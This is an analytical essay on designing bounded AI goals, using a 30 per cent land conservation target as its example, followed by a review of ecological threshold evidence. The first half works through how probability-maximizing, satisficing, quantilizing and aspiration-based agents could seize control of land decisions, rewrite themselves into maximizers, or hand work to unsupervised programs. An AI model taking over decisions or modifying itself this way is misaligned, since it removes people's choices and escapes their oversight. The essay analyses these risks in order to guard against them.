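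The example gives the probability maximizer no such scruples, but Thorstad argues that real systems may be different. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A conversation about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. The arithmetic does support his argument, though, because the agent would choose the ordinary plan if it counted a takeover as a loss worth more than 0.049 of a success. If the ordinary plan worked only 20 per cent of the time, the loss would have to count for about 0.8.

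### Can a satisficer stay a satisficer?

An obvious repair is to let the agent accept any plan with at least, say, a 90 per cent chance of success. Both the ordinary plan and the takeover plan would pass, so the agent would not need to take anything over, but the rule would give it no way to choose between them. In Simon's model, the order of the search determined which option was chosen. Somebody would therefore have to make sure that an AI agent's search reaches harmless plans first.

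Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent with a threshold goal (a satisficer) can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer can be expected to do at least as well as a satisficer with the same objective, so the satisficer could reach any level its own plan would reach by rewriting itself and letting the maximizer find the plan. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concluded that, without very good rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers.

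The argument shows only that an agent of this kind may become a maximizer, a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. As a commenter pointed out, an agent whose current plan already meets its target has no incentive to change. Another commenter, BruceyB, gave an example of an agent that does. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins it, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9, so she has an incentive to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the toss.

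That case depends on the contestant deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9, with no rewriting. But she would then be acting just as a maximizer does for that one game, and Armstrong accepted the point as support for his argument.

The discussion also exposed an ambiguity in what a satisficer's target applies to. Like the target for average heron numbers, a target for the expected share of land allows extreme outcomes: a 30 per cent chance of conserving all the world's land and a 70 per cent chance of conserving none meets a target of 30 per cent exactly. Capping the credit for each outcome at 30 per cent cuts the gamble's expected credit to 9 per cent, but it makes the agent a maximizer again, now with a bounded score. When a commenter proposed a score that falls to zero if the agent overshoots, Armstrong replied that this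 too was a maximizer with a bounded utility function and that the rest was a dispute about words.

A more practical worry from the same thread is that an agent could meet its target by delegating to a simple program that acquires reserves as fast as it can, and then lose interest. The program would continue past 30 per cent unsupervised, causing harm even though the agent's own goal was bounded.

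### After the deadline and outside the 30 per cent

A deadline does help with Bostrom's problem. Nothing an agent does in 2031 can change how much land was conserved at the end of 2030, so if the goal concerns only that date, further checking has no value. *Superintelligence 12* notes more generally that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

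The same deadline leaves the agent no reason to keep the areas protected afterwards. If cheap leases that expire on 1 January 2031 count as much as permanent reserves, an agent with even a slight preference for saving resources will choose the leases. The GBF rules this out by requiring lasting outcomes, but a goal that specifies only the number and the date omits that requirement.

Extending the goal to "at least 30 per cent in every year from 2030" restores and strengthens the case for control. Suppose that governments acting freely would have a 1 per cent chance each year of letting the total slip below 30 per cent, and that an agent in control of land decisions could cut this to 0.1 per cent. Control would raise the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent over one year, and from 37 to 90 per cent over a century. People could instead set a separate task each year. An agent with the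 2031 task would then gain nothing from controlling 2032, but it might also spend the reserves' whole endowment by December, so somebody else would have to look after the long term.

A floor of 30 per cent also places no condition on the other 70. An agent pursuing it has no direct reason either to damage that land or to protect it. If selling logging rights outside the reserves would pay for more wardens inside them and raise the chance of success from 95 to 97 per cent, an agent that maximizes the probability of success would sell the rights.

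A range goal solves part of this problem. If the conserved share must stay between 30 and 35 per cent, overshooting becomes a failure. With the same standard deviation of one percentage point, aiming for 32.5 per cent is best and succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time. Conserving more land would not improve those odds, but greater precision would. Halving the standard deviation makes success practically certain, and an agent could halve it by controlling what landowners and governments do. A range therefore limits how much land the agent takes but makes exact control over that land more valuable.

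Side constraints can rule out the takeover directly if someone has described it well enough. "Do not seize control of land decisions" covers a coup, but perhaps not the quiet purchase of every indebted farm in a province. No agent can be entirely sure that its plan will lead to no evictions, so a constraint that demands zero risk forbids nearly everything. One that demands the lowest possible risk leads to the same endless checking as before. A stated limit, such as at most a 1 per cent chance of any eviction, avoids both problems.

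| Goal | Does more control pay? | After 2030 | The other 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: at least 30 per cent at the end of 2030 | Yes, and so does overshooting | No reason to keep the areas | No condition |
| Floor: at least 30 per cent in every year from 2030 | Yes, and more so over longer periods | Areas stay protected | No condition |
| Range: 30 to 35 per cent at the end of 2030 | Yes, for precision; overshooting fails | No reason to keep the areas | At least 65 per cent stays outside the reserves, in any condition |
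| Side constraint: no evictions, no clearing outside the reserves | Only by means that the constraint leaves open | Depends on how long the constraint lasts | Protected from clearing |

A designer could combine these, for example by setting a yearly range with side constraints. But an agent that maximizes its chance of meeting the combined goal still has reason to seek certainty. Several researchers have therefore tried to change the agent's choice rule as well as its goal.

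### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what a person might do.

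This rule limits the expected harm. Inside the top tenth, every action is ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and outside it every action has a probability of zero. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected value of any cost that cannot be negative rises at most tenfold. In general:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

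Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans that human conservation planners might propose amounts to a takeover. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses a takeover at most once in 1,000 times, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most once in 100. A maximizer always chooses a takeover if that plan ranks highest. The quantilizer's bound also holds for harms that nobody thought to specify, and Taylor proved that no other rule achieves higher expected utility with the same guarantee.

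MIRI also answers Armstrong by arguing that handing a decision to a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people rarely hand decisions to maximizers, the base distribution gives that action a low probability, so the quantilizer will rarely take it.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If 1 in 20 of the planners' proposals involved evicting people to make a reserve, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could evict people half the time and still respect the bound. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It also describes how adjusting *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. This could happen with the heavy-tailed errors in the previous section, where 1 plan in 1,000 had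 a faulty score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would pick a faulty plan at most 1 per cent of the time, but one with *q* = 0.001 might pick a faulty plan every time.

Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. Each decision can make an unusual action up to 1/*q* times as likely, and these factors multiply across decisions. Suppose a takeover needs three steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. A person would complete it once in a million times, but an agent that quantilizes every step with *q* = 0.1 could complete it once in 1,000 times. Conserving 30 per cent of the world's land would take many more than three decisions. The agent could instead choose one complete plan at the start, which keeps the bound at 1/*q*, but it would then need a base distribution over complete plans, and people have never carried out a plan on this scale.

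An ambitious target is a problem for a quantilizer too. If hardly any plan that people would propose reaches 30 per cent, most of the best tenth will also fail. Lowering *q* selects better plans but weakens the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

### Aspiration-based agents

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has no utility function. The user picks several quantities to track, such as hectares conserved and money spent, and specifies a region of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. The agent does not try to maximize or minimize any of these quantities. The aspiration set must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set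 stays inside it.

Before it acts, the agent prepares as follows.

1. It takes a model of the world that lists every state, every action and the probability of each result.
2. It finds a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The expected totals of the reference policies must surround a point in the aspiration set, as the corners of a triangle do when there are two quantities.
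3. It works backwards from the final states to calculate what each reference policy would yield from every state and after every action. This shows which totals are still within reach.

Then, at each decision, the agent goes through five further steps.

1. For each corner, it lists the actions that lead from the current aspiration towards that corner.
2. It picks one candidate from each of these lists, and one "free" candidate from all the available actions, by any method the designer likes.
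3. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set fits within what would still be attainable after that action.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates such that the average of the shifted sets lies inside the original aspiration. Among the probabilities that work, it chooses those that favour the free candidate most.
5. It draws an action, carries it out, observes the result and adjusts the aspiration to fit the new state.

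To illustrate the mixing with one quantity, suppose the agent aspires to an expected total of 30 per cent of land. Its free candidate is to found large national parks, after which it can attain any expected total from 36 to 60 per cent. The aspiration after founding the parks is therefore 36, the attainable value closest to 30. A candidate in the other direction, founding small community reserves, allows expected totals from 17 to 27, so the aspiration after that action is 27. The agent founds the parks with probability 1/3 and the reserves with probability 2/3, because 36 × 1/3 + 27 × 2/3 = 30. If 30 had been attainable after the free candidate, the agent would have chosen that candidate with certainty.

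If the initial aspiration is attainable, the procedure keeps it attainable at every step, and Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up inside the set. The procedure also takes fairly little computation, since the preparation work grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and result. They have not proved how long the search for reference policies takes, but simulations suggest that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of quantities.

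The guarantee covers only the average. In the land example, the agent aims for 27 per cent two-thirds of the time, which would miss the GBF's target. Dima and colleagues describe a helpful special case in which the quantities are probabilities of events. The user could ask for at least a 90 per cent chance of conserving 30 per cent of land and at most a 1 per cent chance of any forced takeover. The ordinary plan meets both conditions, but the takeover plan fails the second. In effect, this combines a threshold goal with a side constraint and limits how much certainty each needs.

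Without the second condition, the design can still allow a plan the user wants to exclude. Suppose the user asks only for a probability of success between 0.90 and 0.97, hoping to rule out a takeover that succeeds with probability 0.999. An agent could launch the takeover 95 per cent of the time and do nothing otherwise, which gives an overall success probability of 0.949. With a single quantity, one of the two reference policies is the maximizing policy, and its actions are always among the candidates.

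Much therefore depends on how the agent picks its candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions close to a default policy learned from people, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable, an ability they loosely relate to power-seeking. They advise against fully optimising any such criterion, and would rather use it to make some choices more likely than others.

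The proofs assume a finite world in which no state recurs and the agent knows every probability. Nobody has a model of the world's land that meets these conditions. Dima and colleagues report promising early results from experiments with learned estimates for a single quantity.

One of them, Jobst Heitzig, has since co-written a paper on a rather different design, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), in which the agent's objective is to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power in this measure, while at one setting a person who can only choose between two coin tosses has none. The agent maximizes "softly", taking better actions more often without always taking the best. Taking over land decisions would presumably score badly,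 since it would remove choices from nearly everyone. But a higher score is again always better, so the design's safety depends on how well the measure captures power and how softly the agent maximizes.

### Homeostatic objectives

Living bodies suggest another design. A body does not try to be as warm as possible; it corrects its temperature in either direction. A homeostatic objective does the same for each of several quantities, by penalizing departures from a set point on both sides. A common form is

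penalty = *w*₁(*x*₁ − *s*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *s*₂)² + ...

where each *x* is a quantity, *s* is its set point and *w* is a weight. The agent tries to keep the total penalty low.

On scales where each set point is 100, and with a weight of 1 for each species, the wetland with 200 herons, 100 frogs and 30 orchids has a penalty of 100² + 0² + 70² = 14,900, although the average of the three is 110. Adding herons would now increase the penalty. Squaring the gaps also favours work on the largest ones, much as a sensible warden would. Restoring orchids from 30 to 40 removes 1,300 points of penalty, while going from 90 to 100 removes only 100.

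The weakness appears when the quantities are uncertain. The expected value of a squared gap is the square of the average gap plus the variance. Once herons average 100, the agent can reduce the penalty further only by making their numbers vary less. It might dam the stream to prevent floods or feed the birds through the winter. Many marsh species depend on having both wet and dry years, so perfect steadiness would harm the marsh. An agent managing a country's forests would have a similar reason to make human behaviour more predictable.

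Setting the penalty to zero within a band, such as 80 to 150, allows for natural variation. It also turns the objective into a range goal for each species, so the agent still has the same incentive to make sure each population stays inside its band. The designer must also choose bands that are compatible with one another and revise them if the climate shifts. Because a homeostatic goal has no end date, the agent has a reason to stay in operation for as long as the marsh's populations might drift.

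### Satisficing within planetary limits

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to economics. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for wealthy nations, and argue that AI systems built in an economy devoted to endless growth are likely to pursue it too. They recommend replacing optimization with satisficing, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on another or taking any objective to an extreme.

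O'Neill and colleagues use the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth, as their guide. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need in areas such as health and education, and its outer ring marks limits on human pressure on the planet, though scientists dispute whether those limits are real thresholds. O'Neill and colleagues suggest giving AI the task of "getting us into the Doughnut", and find it harder to imagine a paperclip-style disaster resulting from that goal than from maximizing GDP.

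The proposal handles substitution within an index well, because a surplus of education cannot make up for a collapsed fishery. Setting limits on both sides also partly protects things that a list of conservation targets would ignore, such as people's food supply.

It is weaker against an agent that maximizes its probability of success. O'Neill and colleagues stress that satisficing means more than stopping once the minimums are met, but they give no rule for choosing among the plans that would meet them. For a probability maximizer, having many thresholds would make taking over more attractive. Suppose it could satisfy each of the nine planetary boundaries, independently, with probability 0.95 by ordinary means and 0.999 by taking over. Its chance of satisfying all nine would be 63 per cent by ordinary means and 99 per cent by taking over, a gap of 36 percentage points, compared with about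 5 for a single threshold.

In the 2011 discussion of his post, Armstrong had already observed that an agent with several thresholds to meet is equivalent to an agent with a single target, which is to keep the smallest margin above zero. A commenter replied that the number of thresholds still matters in practice, because as they cover more of what people value, it becomes harder for a plan to meet them all while wrecking what they leave out. Both points seem right. Extra thresholds probably make the final state better for people, but they don't restrain how the agent gets there.

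The size of the task matters too. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries while billions of people lack essentials, so getting into the Doughnut would mean rebuilding much of the world economy. A quantilizer that imitates ordinary human decisions would probably not manage this, and an aspiration-based agent might find that no plan in its model reaches the acceptable region. The agents most likely to succeed are those powerful enough for a takeover to be feasible. The Doughnut also has no deadline, so an agent responsible for keeping the world inside it would have the long-horizon incentive for control.

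Other parts of the proposal don't depend on the agent's goal. O'Neill and colleagues want caps on energy and materials, possibly including "compute budgets" for AI. They also prefer specialized tools that people use to solve particular problems over agents that make decisions for them. A cap on computing limits endless verification even if the agent would otherwise continue, and a planning tool that can only recommend reserves cannot seize a land registry. These measures work only while people can enforce them and are willing to reject a bad recommendation. But they address the takeover plan more directly than the Doughnut does, because they limit what the system can do.

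## Whether the numbers mark real ecological limits

How much is lost by stopping at a target depends on whether the target matches an ecological limit. If ecosystems collapsed with less than 30 per cent of land and sea protected and were secure with more, stopping at 30 would lose nothing. If each extra percentage point helps nature a little, then 30 is only the figure people agreed on, and stopping there gives up further gains.

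### Where 30 per cent came from

Percentage targets are older than most of the evidence for them. A world congress on national parks proposed protecting 10 per cent of land in 1982, and a United Nations commission proposed 12 per cent in 1987, as Woodley, Locke and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Review of Evidence for Area-Based Conservation Targets*. Both figures were meant to protect a sample of each type of ecosystem, but they did not take into account whether the species in the sample would survive. In 2010 governments adopted the Aichi targets, the GBF's predecessors, which called for protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea by 2020. Woodley and colleagues describe those numbers as arbitrary. Negotiators wanted targets that were achievable but would still push countries to do more.

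The 30 per cent figure emerged through the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. At its 2014 parks congress, many delegates wanted at least 30 per cent of the planet in reserves that allow no fishing, logging or other extraction, and 50 per cent under some protection. In a 2016 resolution, the IUCN called for protecting at least 30 per cent of each marine habitat, again with the aim of no extraction. By 2021 the figure was in the first draft of the GBF for both land and sea, and Woodley (2021) called it "an absolute minimum". The final Target 3 kept the figure but dropped the earlier aim of no extraction, permitting sustainable use inside the areas.

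Woodley and colleagues wrote their review to inform those negotiations. They searched for studies that estimated how much area conservation needs, scanned 1,656 papers and examined 70 in detail. An IUCN task force commissioned the review. Its chair, Harvey Locke, co-wrote the review and also co-founded a movement to protect half the Earth. The review is therefore not neutral, but it reports the individual estimates, so readers can judge them. A selection shows how much they vary.

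| What the area has to achieve | Where | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contain every species of higher vertebrate at least once | World's land | 7.7% |
| Cover known species groups, ecological regions and important sites | World's land | 27.9% |
| Meet conservation and fishery objectives | Sea | 37% (average of many studies) |
| Minimize the extinction risk of land mammals | World's land except Antarctica | 60% |
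| Keep enough forest to prevent a change to savannah | Amazon basin | 60–80% |
| Contain every plant species at least once | World's land | 74.3% |

The figures of 7.7 and 74.3 per cent come from applying the same method to different organisms. The land is divided into squares of about 12,000 square kilometres, and the total is the smallest set of squares that together include every species. Plants need more land because so many of them grow in only one small region. Smaller squares give lower totals, but they may be too small for a species to live on.

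Most of these estimates come from systematic conservation planning, in which researchers choose what to protect and how much of it, and a computer finds an efficient set of places. Each item they add to the list of things to protect raises the total area. The biologist E. O. Wilson used the species–area curve, an empirical rule that the number of species is proportional to area raised to a small power. He estimated that half the Earth would hold 85 per cent of species, which implies a power of about 0.23. On the same curve, 17 per cent of the Earth would hold 66 per cent of species, 30 per cent would hold 75, and 70 per cent would hold 92. The curve flattens gradually, with no abrupt change at 30 per cent or any other point.

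The remaining method is to estimate the smallest area that keeps an ecosystem working, which would be a real ecological limit. Amazon trees return so much water to the air that the forest makes much of its own rain, and some researchers predict that losing 40 per cent of the tree cover would turn the basin irreversibly to savannah. About half of that loss has already happened. This is a real threshold, but it applies to only one forest, and staying above it means keeping 60 per cent of the tree cover, twice the GBF's figure of 30 per cent.

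Woodley and colleagues conclude that the literature supports protecting at least 30 per cent of the Earth and perhaps 70 or more, although they concede that "there is no unequivocal answer". The evidence for the 30 per cent minimum is weaker than they suggest. They write in the abstract that narrower studies "rarely" produce estimates below 30 per cent, and in the discussion that such studies "never" do, yet they report 27.9 per cent in one place and 7.7 in another. There is better support for the finding that 17 per cent is too little for nearly any ambitious list of things to save.

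The best-known higher estimate is 44 per cent of land, or 64 million square kilometres, from Allan, Possingham and colleagues (2022), in *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity*. They combined important sites for biodiversity, ecologically intact areas, and the best locations for representing species' ranges and ecological regions. More than 1.8 billion people live on this land. "Conservation attention" ranges from strict protection to ordinary land-use policy, so the 44 per cent is not directly comparable with Target 3's 30 per cent. The true figure may be higher because the model left out plants, as Anthropocene Magazine's *How much land is needed to stop the biodiversity crisis* (2022) notes.

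The estimate also depends partly on how much intact land is left, because it counts that land, so it doesn't measure how much nature can be lost before an ecological limit is crossed. If a large wilderness were cleared, a new calculation might give a smaller area needed for conservation. Allan and colleagues expected 1.3 million square kilometres of the land they identified, about 2 per cent, to be at risk of conversion by 2030, according to the abstract on TABLE, a food-research website. Nothing in their method implies that losing the first or the last of those kilometres would cross such a limit.

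Research can show roughly how much area a given list of species and places requires, but people choose the list. Governments chose a number near the bottom of the published range. *Protected area targets post-2020*, by Visconti, Butchart and colleagues, proposed that governments retain and restore the value of all globally significant sites instead of setting a percentage. That would tie the goal to what people care about, but there would no longer be a total that anyone can check.

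### The search for thresholds

Even if 30 per cent is a compromise, ecosystems might have sharp limits somewhere. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, looked for such limits in 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observational studies. Each measurement compares a disturbed place with an undisturbed one, for example by plant growth on fertilized and unfertilized plots, and records how strong the disturbance was. The researchers sorted the measurements into 36 cases, such as the effect of warming on corals, and ran three tests for sharp limits on each.

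- **Does the response change at all as the pressure increases?** It did in 23 cases.
- **Does the spread of responses change sharply?** If some sites have crossed a threshold and others have not, results should scatter more widely. The spread changed in 8 cases, but in 3 of those it grew only at the most extreme pressure and in 2 it shrank.
- **Do the responses fall into two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems flipped between two states?** They did in none.

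That left 3 of the 36 cases with a pattern that fits a threshold: land-use change and mammal numbers, warming and corals, and fertilizer and the respiration of soil microbes. Usually, the change grew gradually with the pressure, with a great deal of variation. Some sites changed more than fivefold under the weakest pressures, so a low level of disturbance did not guarantee safety.

The tests could easily have missed real thresholds. When Hillebrand and colleagues ran them on simulated data with thresholds built in, moderate random noise made the test for two groups useless. Few of the experiments lasted longer than some tens of generations of the organisms studied. The data also covered processes such as growth and feeding rather than which species were present. They mostly concerned the strength of a pressure, whereas Target 3 concerns an amount of land. The results are therefore only indirect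 evidence about the 30 per cent figure.

Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, objected to pooling. Suppose ten lakes each turn abruptly from clear to murky, the first at one unit of fertilizer, the second at two, and so on up to ten. Every lake has a threshold, yet the share of clear lakes falls smoothly, by a tenth with each added unit. Studies of individual ecosystems have found such abrupt shifts, and a smooth average does not refute them. Lade and colleagues accept that the limit in a particular place is hard to predict. They argue that knowing a threshold exists can still make people more careful, and that a safe limit can be based on other grounds, such as the natural range of variation or expert judgement.

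The two groups disagree less about the data than about what managers should do with them. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand worries that people who wait for a clear tipping point will overlook small losses and come to accept a degraded ecosystem as normal. Lade and colleagues worry that managers who ignore partial evidence of a threshold will cross it and be unable to go back. Whether each place changes gradually or flips at its own unknown point, the worldwide total has no level at which further conservation stops being useful. A designer who makes an objective flat above 30 per cent is therefore making a choice about the agent, for reasons that don't come from ecology.

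### The planetary boundary for biodiversity

The most ambitious attempt at a global limit is the planetary boundaries framework, which a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström introduced in 2009. It sets limits for nine processes that help keep the Earth in the state in which civilization developed. The biodiversity limit was originally 10 extinctions per million species per year. The framework now calls this part "biosphere integrity" and adds a second measure, the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent. The boundary for that share is 10 per cent, and high risk begins at 20 per cent.

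The world exceeds both boundaries. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the framework's annual assessment, puts the extinction rate at 100 per million and people's share of plant growth at 21 per cent. Goal A's tenfold cut would bring the extinction rate down to the boundary. The previous year's assessment put the plant figure at 30 per cent, according to Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). That drop is about as large as the boundary value itself, and it more likely reflects a change in data or method, since nature can hardly have recovered that much in a year.

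Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argued that the limit has no scientific basis. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they wiped out so many species that the global extinction rate for those decades would have been exceptional, but no global collapse followed. The three researchers also saw "an acute moral hazard", because people may conclude that growth within a safe operating space is harmless and that they can keep depleting the planet as long as it isn't obviously collapsing. Montoya and Donohue later worked on Hillebrand's study, so the two critiques are not independent.

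Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen replied in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), which the Stockholm Resilience Centre published when the article first appeared online. They wrote that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that a boundary is not a tipping point. Elsewhere they compared a boundary to a fence near a cliff. They answered the moral hazard charge by arguing that returning to the safe side would require transforming how people manage land and sea, and that societies would have to keep up the new practices to stay there. The world has done this with the ozone layer. They also asked why the charge shouldn't apply to the Aichi targets of 17 and 10 per cent, which Montoya and colleagues had praised. They added that the biodiversity and land boundaries together imply keeping about half of all land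 natural.

The reply is right about tipping points, at least under the framework's formal definition, and the comparison with Aichi is fair. But it only partly answers the concern about moral hazard. It explains why a society that has reached the limit would have to keep working to stay there. Montoya and colleagues were also worried about those who are well within the limit and see no harm in moving closer to it. Globally, this problem hardly arises for extinctions, because the rate is ten times the limit. It does arise for a country that conserves 60 per cent of its land when the global target is 30 per cent.

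The remaining dispute was mostly about definitions. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm complained in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that the measures kept changing and that nobody could estimate genetic diversity for a whole planet. Rockström and his co-authors replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange* (2018) that they had defined every term in a 2015 paper. Neither side persuaded the other, and much of the disagreement arose because they value different things in a target. Montoya and colleagues liked the 17 per cent target because managers can act on it and check it, although it doesn't mark an ecological limit. The planetary boundary is meant to describe the state of the whole living world, and is much harder to measure.

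Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, argue that if the world had passed a disastrous limit, African wildlife should show signs of it. They examined 1,623 series of population counts, 65 per cent of which contain only two to four counts. In series with seven or more counts, average growth is positive or close to zero. Of the 14 species with the best data, only the black rhino is mostly declining, because of poaching. This is good evidence against a general collapse in the populations that people count. It is weaker evidence against a boundary whose defenders don't predict such a collapse, and Pimm and colleagues acknowledge that many of these animals now occupy a fraction of their former range.

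### Limits close to home

A limit may be easier to defend at the scale where ecological processes operate. Awaz Mohamed and colleagues reviewed how much natural or semi-natural habitat farmed and built-up landscapes need to keep providing services such as pollination and pest control. Their 2024 paper, *Securing Nature's Contributions to People requires at least 20%–25% (semi-)natural habitat in human-modified landscapes*, applies that minimum to each square kilometre. Scale matters because a wild bee that nests in a hedge can pollinate the next field but not one 50 kilometres away.

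A country could conserve 30 per cent of its land in remote mountains and leave its farmland bare, but a minimum for every square kilometre would prevent this. Large reserves would still be needed, because small patches of habitat such as hedges can't support animals like elephants. Mohamed and colleagues accept that the amount needed depends on the place and the ecosystem service. The minimum is probably best understood as the level at which several useful functions become unreliable in many landscapes, which is roughly the kind of limit that Lade and colleagues thought pooled data could help to set.

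### A floor for when nobody knows the limit

Economists argued for minimum levels of natural resources long before anyone proposed planetary boundaries. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued that some renewable resources have a "critical zone" where stopping and reversing depletion becomes uneconomical. He proposed a safe minimum standard of keeping enough of the resource to stay out of that zone. Richard Bishop developed the idea for threatened species in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), and added that society should keep the minimum unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

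The standard suits cases where nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. Suppose that draining a marsh would bring a benefit of 10 but destroy a plant that can cure a disease. If the disease arrives and there is no cure, the loss is 100. Draining the marsh could therefore lead to a net loss of 90, while keeping it would lose at most the benefit of 10. A planner who wants to minimize the worst possible loss would keep the marsh.

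Richard Ready and Bishop showed in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (1991) that this argument is fragile. Suppose the disease is certain to arrive, but nobody knows whether the plant can cure it. Draining the marsh now leads to a loss of 90 in either case. Keeping it leads to a loss of 100 if the plant turns out to be useless, so the same rule recommends draining. A planner could instead minimize the worst regret, meaning the gap between the result and the best result that was possible. That planner keeps the marsh in both versions, because the worst regret is 90 from draining and 10 from keeping. The case for a floor therefore depends on the rule chosen for deciding under ignorance as well as on the ecology.

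If a limit exists but its position is unknown, the floor also has to include a margin. If the true limit for a region is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, conserving 30 per cent of the region has a 25 per cent chance of being enough, and conserving 44 per cent has a 60 per cent chance. The chance rises steadily until 60 per cent is conserved, so conserving more is better well past 30 per cent, just as it would be if there were no sharp limit and the benefits grew gradually.

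30x30 lacks Bishop's exception, which limits what the goal may cost and so sets a point at which people should stop trying. When ordinary measures are failing, an agent that follows a safe minimum standard would report that the cost has become too high instead of turning to extreme measures. Somebody still has to decide what cost is unacceptable, and Bishop thought economics alone couldn't settle that, because it involves what people owe to later generations.

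### Preventing improvement for no reason

A problem remains even if a threshold is in the right place and the world has met it. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley criticized the moral theory that an act is permissible if its results are good enough. He argued that such a theory permits people to prevent a better outcome for no reason.

Suppose a warden manages a wetland whose index has a target of 100. The index is at 110, and a restored stream is about to raise it to 150. The warden shuts the sluice and gains nothing by it, and the index stays at 110. The theory permits this because the result is still good enough, but nearly everyone would say that the warden did wrong.

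Defenders of satisficing usually want to excuse people from exhausting sacrifices, but the warden's case involves no sacrifice. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) therefore proposes limiting how much effort morality can demand, instead of how good a result it can demand. Leaving the sluice open takes no effort, so the warden must leave it open. This answers Bradley but gives up the threshold on outcomes, because the agent must do as much good as it can with any given amount of effort.

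An artificial agent with a threshold goal is indifferent between 110 and 150, so it will shut the sluice to save even a trivial amount of electricity. The problem therefore matters even if the agent isn't spiteful.

A natural reply is to keep the threshold and add a rule against deterioration. Rockström and his co-authors gave a version of this reply when they wrote that societies must sustain what they have achieved. How well the rule works depends on what counts as deterioration. The table applies four versions of the rule to a country that conserves 60 per cent of its land.

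| Rule added to "at least 30 per cent" | Agent cuts the share from 60 to 31 | Agent blocks a rise from 60 to 70 | What happens to the limit on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fall below 30 again | Allowed | Allowed | Stays at 30 |
| Never fall below the starting level | Forbidden | Allowed | Moves to 60 |
| Never fall below the highest level so far | Forbidden | Allowed | Rises with every gain |
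| Never leave things worse than if the agent had done nothing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Level stays at 30; the rule restricts means |

The rules that use an earlier level as the baseline prevent the decline towards the line that worried Montoya and colleagues. They don't address Bradley's case, because nothing falls when the warden shuts the sluice.

A rule based on the highest level so far can make that behaviour worse. Every gain raises the standard the agent must meet from then on, so an agent trying to ensure that it complies has a reason to prevent good years. Natural variation makes this a serious problem. If a heron population varies at random around a steady average, the chance that five yearly counts each exceed the one before is 1 in 120. The agent could avoid failure by keeping the count low at first and letting it rise a little at a time. The goal also no longer has a fixed upper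 limit, because the agent must defend every gain for ever, even though it never has to seek one.

The European Union's water law forbids governments to let rivers and lakes deteriorate, and it grades each aspect of their condition, such as fish or plant life, in five classes. In a 2015 case about deepening the river Weser, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a drop of one class in any aspect counts as deterioration, even if the overall grade stays the same. For an aspect already in the lowest class, any worsening counts. A government therefore cannot make up for a drop in the fish grade by improving plant life. Above the lowest class, the rule allows some ordinary fluctuation, but it also allows a slow decline within a class.

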